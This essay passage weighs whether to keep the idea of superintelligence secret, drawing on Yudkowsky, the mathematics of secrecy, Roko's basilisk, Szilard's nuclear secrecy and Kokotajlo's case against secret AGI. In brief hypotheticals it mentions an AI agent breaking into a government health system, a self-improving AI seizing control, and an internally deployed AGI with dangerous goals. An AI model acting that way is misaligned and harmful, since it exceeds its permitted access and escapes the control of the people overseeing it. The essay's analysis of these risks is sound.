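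It would also help to compare attackers with peaceful people who read the same websites and believed the same things, because studying only the attackers makes whatever they read look dangerous. In the April case, a trial could reveal whether Moreno-Gama first became ill before or after he first read about extinction.

### What movements and companies can do

Stop AI's response to Kirchner is the clearest example of a protest group acting as a safeguard. By its own account, it refused him access to its money, expelled him, and told the police and the companies it was protesting against. Fellow members will often notice that someone is becoming dangerous before the police do, so a group that cooperates with its opponents' security staff can protect people in a way that outsiders can't. Members are more likely to cooperate if the group has already made clear that it rejects violence, as PauseAI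 has.

During the November alert, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with its logo. In an internal warning, the company mentioned that the man had been to its offices before, so it was evidently keeping some track of the activists who visited. Such tracking is reasonable when somebody has made a threat, but watching everyone who joins a lawful protest is harder to justify. It could also backfire, because activists who think the companies are spying on them will be slower to phone those companies about a worrying member.

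The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns against confusing extremists with the much larger number of people who are sceptical of technology. It describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern that do not necessarily lead to radicalization. A company that used the April attack to discredit all its critics would be making that mistake. It would also make it easier for another desperate person to believe that nobody will listen.

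## Can the idea be kept quiet, and what does silence cost?

Even if silence could prevent some hostility, it would have to last until the machine existed or opposition could no longer affect it. Complete secrecy was impossible, because Good's paper had been in libraries since 1965 and Yudkowsky put his plan on a public website. Supporters of silence only needed to keep the idea from people who weren't looking for it, but Yudkowsky doubted that even this would work for long.

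### The "But someone will" rule

His reason was what he called the "But someone will" rule. If the Singularitarians didn't spread the idea, somebody else would, because it was too powerful to stay among a few enthusiasts. He also assumed that the hostile versions he feared would appear and spread, so supporters who waited would be talking to people who had already heard about the Singularity from its opponents.

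Yudkowsky saw four ways to deal with this. Supporters could reach people first with a favourable version or with an answer to the hostile one, make the favourable version spread faster, or alter the hostile version so that people who believed it did not act on it. He thought the rule made it "somewhat moot" whether it was ethical to leave out "the average guy", who would find out eventually. But finding out eventually is little use to someone who would have objected earlier.

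The rule is plausible because silence lasts only if everyone keeps it. Suppose 20 people know about something, and each has a 10% chance of deciding that the public should hear about it. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the person most willing to talk decides for everyone. This is a good reason to expect silence to fail, but a weaker reason to break it, since all 20 people could use the same excuse. Someone who speaks today because another person would have spoken in ten years still ends the silence ten years early.

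Yudkowsky was soon proved right that someone would speak publicly. In April 2000, three months after he announced the *Plan*, *Wired*, one of the magazines he hoped to use, printed a long essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and proposed giving up the most dangerous research. His worry had begun with a conversation with Kurzweil, who was optimistic about all three technologies. The essay did much less than Yudkowsky had feared. No ban followed, and for years most people still didn't think about superintelligence.

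### How long can people keep a secret?

The pseudonymous writer of 2011 wanted to hide more than Yudkowsky did, including the real purpose of an international AGI project. That is an ordinary secret, which any of the people who know it can give away. Suppose *N* people know it, and each independently has a probability *p* of disclosing it in any one year. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*, so the secret survives for *t* years with probability

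(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

A large group is unlikely to keep a secret for long, even if each member is very discreet. If 1,000 people know the secret and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year (*p* = 0.001), it has about a 37% chance of surviving one year and a 0.7% chance of surviving five.

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is hard to measure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three real secrets to find out whether people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The last column below uses his estimates in the simple formula above.

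| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance of a leak, per person | Chance that 1,000 such people keep a secret for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government surveillance of internet users (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million | 98% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million | 98% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 29% |
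| The example above | 1,000 | – | 1,000 in a million | 0.7% |

The example's *p* is therefore about four times Grimes's highest estimate and nearly 250 times his lowest. He calculated that, at his lowest estimate, about 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. The 2011 writer's model was CERN, which has a staff of roughly 2,500. A secret shared by that many people would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years at Grimes's lowest estimate and a 0.2% chance at his highest, so the range can support opposite views about secrecy.

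Grimes used a slightly different formula. He worked out the chance φ that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and treated it as a constant yearly rate, so the secret survives *t* years with probability e^(−φ*t*). For 1,000 people and a *p* of 0.001, this gives 53% after one year and 4% after five, compared with 37% and 0.7% under the other formula. The two formulas nearly agree when leaks are rare, but φ cannot exceed 1, so Grimes's formula always gives a secret at least a 37% chance of lasting a year, however many people know it.

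In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out another mistake. Grimes's formula gave wrong results when the number of people changed. For a shrinking group, the chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main conclusions stood because they assumed a group of constant size.

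A secret becomes harder to keep as a movement recruits more people. If 100 people know it and *p* is 0.001, they have a 61% chance of keeping it for five years. If the group doubles every year, reaching 1,600 people in the fifth, the chance falls to about 4.5%. The Singularitarians wanted more programmers and donors, each of whom might have talked.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) raises more basic objections. Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't, so people may be better at keeping secrets than his three cases suggest. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as insiders in the PRISM case, although many of them probably knew nothing about it. He did this to be generous to the conspirators, because dividing one leak among 30,000 people makes each of them look very discreet.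 The two problems bias the estimate of *p* in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The Tuskegee case is the closest parallel to silence about superintelligence. Doctors published their findings in medical journals but hid the study from the men they were studying. It became a scandal only in 1972, after the public health worker Peter Buxtun went to the press. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that temporary, imperfect secrecy is enough for many plans. It may be enough that most people don't believe what they hear, or feel that they can't do anything about it.

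Good's argument about superintelligence was in print for decades before most people heard of it, and the public ignored Hubinger's 2022 warnings until he repeated them in 2026. Silence about the idea ends when many people start to believe it, so a single leak can't end it the way a leak can expose a hidden project.

### Roko's basilisk

Suppressing an idea can make people think it must be important. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it. Even a well-meaning machine could do this, to give people in the past a reason to build it sooner. The threat could only influence people who had heard of it, so reading the post supposedly put you in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

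There are good reasons not to worry about the threat. Punishing people can't change what they have already done, so a machine that existed would gain nothing by carrying it out, unless the machine followed unusual principles of decision-making. But a few readers were badly upset. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site until 2015.

The ban made the basilisk famous. People who supported it couldn't explain why the idea was dangerous without repeating it, so they had to ask everyone else to trust them. Critics on the site complained that this made research on the dangers of AI look ridiculous. Journalists loved the story, and Roko's basilisk is now the only thing from LessWrong that many people have heard of.

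This is only one case, and it has the same weakness as Grimes's sample, because we wouldn't know about any other posts Yudkowsky had deleted without anyone noticing. He was also trying to withdraw something that hundreds of people might already have read, which is harder than never publishing it. A person who doesn't write about superintelligence creates no mystery. But if researchers had pretended to be building something more modest, as the 2011 writer proposed, and someone had found out, it would have made an even better story than the basilisk.

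### Szilard and the physicists

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep a dangerous discovery from the Nazis. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms, and patented it in 1934. The British government agreed to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries should share their most dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that most people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they didn't believe his chain reaction would work and disliked secrecy, and some suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money.

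In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting atom released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who was working on this at Columbia University, to keep the research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" but gave way in March after a long discussion with Szilard and Edward Teller, and asked a journal to delay the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

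The plan failed because of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie that he might send a cable about secrecy later. When several weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. One of Szilard's friends then cabled to ask them to hold back further results. They declined, partly because they believed in open science and partly because they didn't expect everyone else to keep the agreement. They feared that a competitor would publish first and that they would lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power.

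MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study of these events by the researcher Katja Grace. She concluded that Joliot-Curie led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes by publishing how many neutrons uranium releases. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind the United States for other reasons.

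One refusal was enough here, which seems to support the "But someone will" rule, but later secrecy worked better. Weart lists several discoveries that physicists had made by the spring of 1940 and did not publish, including the use of carbon to slow neutrons in a reactor, the production of plutonium, and a way to get enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb. The last two led to the bombs that destroyed Nagasaki and Hiroshima. By that spring Europe was at war, and the physicists no longer needed Szilard to tell them what a bomb might do.

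The atomic scientists were keeping technical secrets. The general idea of an atomic bomb was already public. H. G. Wells put one in a novel in 1914, and in February 1939 an American news service announced that an explosive chain reaction might be possible. So the history is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to hide how it trains its AI, but much less so for anyone who wants to hide the possibility of superintelligence.

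Grace's study also gives some reason to worry less about warning governments. Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee on uranium, but MIRI reports that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme, so the letter may have done less to start the race for the bomb than people usually suppose.

### Afraid of the public's fear

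People who work on a new technology can also overestimate how much silence would gain them. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006) examined what nanotechnologists believed about the public. Rip called these beliefs folk theories because they guided decisions although nobody had tested them systematically. Many nanotechnologists thought that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and then turns against it with "yuck", and they usually cited genetically modified food as the example.

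Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* reports that Rip doubted this account even of genetically modified food. He also found that nanotechnologists were more worried about public fear than surveys justified. Many insiders expected a major backlash from a film of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny machines hunts people. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia", the fear that other people are afraid of nanotechnology, which is similar to elite panic.

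The novel was a bestseller, but nobody has made the film. Yudkowsky had imagined Congress passing a "Nanotechnology Safety Act", but the main nanotechnology law it passed, in 2003, authorized about $3.7 billion for research. Campaigners called for a halt, and one small group in Mexico bombed scientists, but nothing like a general revolt followed.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* describes an experiment in which members of the public read balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits. Their reactions depended on their cultural outlook, and the researchers found no support for the theory that people become more favourable to a technology as they become more familiar with it. If superintelligence is similar, telling the public about it will please some people and alarm others, and silence would prevent the support as well as the alarm.

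Nanotechnology may have avoided a backlash because it turned out to be fairly dull. The self-copying machines were never built, and most people encountered the technology in sunscreen and computer chips. AI has become more alarming as it has improved, so insiders now have more reason to fear the public's reaction than nanotechnologists did.

### Errors, recruits and trust

Secrecy also has drawbacks when it works. Commenters on *Self-improving AGI* argued that a secret project would make more mistakes because fewer people would check its code. One compared this to cryptography, where experts assume a system is insecure until outsiders have been able to study it.

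Having more people examine a design makes a flaw more likely to be caught, by the same arithmetic that makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Ten people would all miss it 82% of the time, but 200 people would all miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Each added person might also talk, so a project can't have both good secrecy and a lot of checking.

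Another commenter replied that the best cryptographic systems had improved through use. Engineers could run a flawed version and then repair it, whereas a flawed AGI might leave no chance for repair. That difference is a reason for more people to check the design before anyone runs it. A better objection to publishing the code is that someone could copy it, change it carelessly and run the result. One participant thought this was unlikely to matter, because most copies of open software fail for lack of marketing and support. But an AI that could improve itself and seize control could do so without either.

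Secret projects also can't learn from one another. The commenter who made the comparison with cryptography imagined three teams, each with an insight that on its own would produce a machine that only seems friendly. If they combined their insights, the result would probably be much safer. A team that found some line of research to be disastrous would also be less likely to warn the others.

These objections are mostly about technical secrecy. A project could publish its code and never mention superintelligence to a newspaper, as Yudkowsky originally planned. But silence about the idea does similar harm, because nobody can look for a solution to a problem they have never heard of. It also means fewer recruits and less money. Jaan Tallinn, who later gave large sums to organizations working on AI safety, became interested after reading Yudkowsky's public essays. He also invested in DeepMind,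 so a supporter of silence could reasonably argue that his example supports both sides.

One commenter argued that secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and has all the money it needs, because it keeps outsiders from interfering. Any other project loses people who could find its mistakes, fund it or discuss its ideas. Very few projects meet both conditions, and a team can easily believe that its project does when it doesn't.

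The greatest harm from silence may be distrust if the public finds out. The commenter who worried about errors added that a project that had lied about its aims would struggle to be believed about anything else. Even an honest project would now look suspicious if the essay's author joined it. The author agreed about the danger, saying the backlash after a discovery would be "absolutely fatal".

Secrecy can make a backlash less likely and still increase the expected harm, because people are angrier when they have been deceived. Suppose openness carries a 30% chance of a backlash that does 10 units of harm, for an expected harm of 3. If secrecy reduces the chance to 20% but the added anger doubles the harm to 20 units, the expected harm rises to 4. This applies mainly to lying. People are likely to be less angry with someone who merely didn't seek them out, especially if that person's views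 were on a website all along.

The writer responded to most of these drawbacks by saying that silence needn't begin for another ten years or so. Waiting would preserve some of the benefits of openness, but opponents could still read the movement's old essays, including the one that recommended secrecy. The silence would also begin just as people were starting to build the machine, when outside checking would be most useful.

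### Secret projects and late disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against AI companies training AGI in secret in a 2025 essay for the project. He warned that a company that built AGI might keep it for internal use for months, using it to do further AI research. Only some employees, and perhaps a few officials, would know what the AGI could do, so few people could notice if its goals were dangerous. Even if the AGI obeyed its owners, a handful of people could gain enormous power before outsiders could object.

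The usual objection is that openness helps competitors. A company can describe what its AI can do without explaining how it works, but even that can help a rival. Joliot-Curie's paper persuaded several governments that a bomb was worth looking into, even though it contained no design for one. Kokotajlo's case for openness is therefore stronger for capabilities that rivals already expect than for a surprising discovery that would set off a race.

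Late disclosure can also reduce trust in a company. Suppose its AI agent breaks into a government health system and does little damage, but the company waits three months to tell anyone. Ministers would wonder what else it hadn't told them.

But some of their anger would be about the break-in itself, and they might have been just as angry if the company had told them on the first day. The example is also about an incident rather than an idea. A government's claim to know about an intrusion into its own system is obvious, and much more specific than the public's claim to hear about a machine that might exist one day.

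### Silence that buys time

A supporter of silence can accept nearly all of this and still say that delay is useful. People who discover a flaw in widely used software often tell its maker first and wait about 90 days before telling everyone else, so that the maker can fix the flaw before criminals learn about it. Hardly anyone thinks this delay wrongs the public, and publishing at once would often do more harm.

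That arrangement works because someone can fix the problem and the silence has a deadline. Yudkowsky's plan had no deadline except the arrival of the machine, if the movement could avoid a public fight for that long, and no one had a fix ready. The public paid little attention to superintelligence for most of the two decades after 2000, and in 2026 Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for making superintelligence safe. Researchers might have made even less progress with angry crowds outside their offices, or they might have made more if thousands of people had heard about the problem sooner.

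The argument for silence is much stronger for technical details. The public doesn't need the recipe for nerve gas to debate whether anyone should make it, or the training code to debate superintelligence. Withholding these details may prevent a careless or malicious person from using them, without stopping voters from learning what the companies are trying to build.

The hardest cases are discoveries like Joliot-Curie's, from which rivals learn that something is possible and the public learns that it is close. A company that made one could inform a regulator immediately and set a date for telling everyone else. Its competitors would learn nothing until then, but the regulator would know in time to object.
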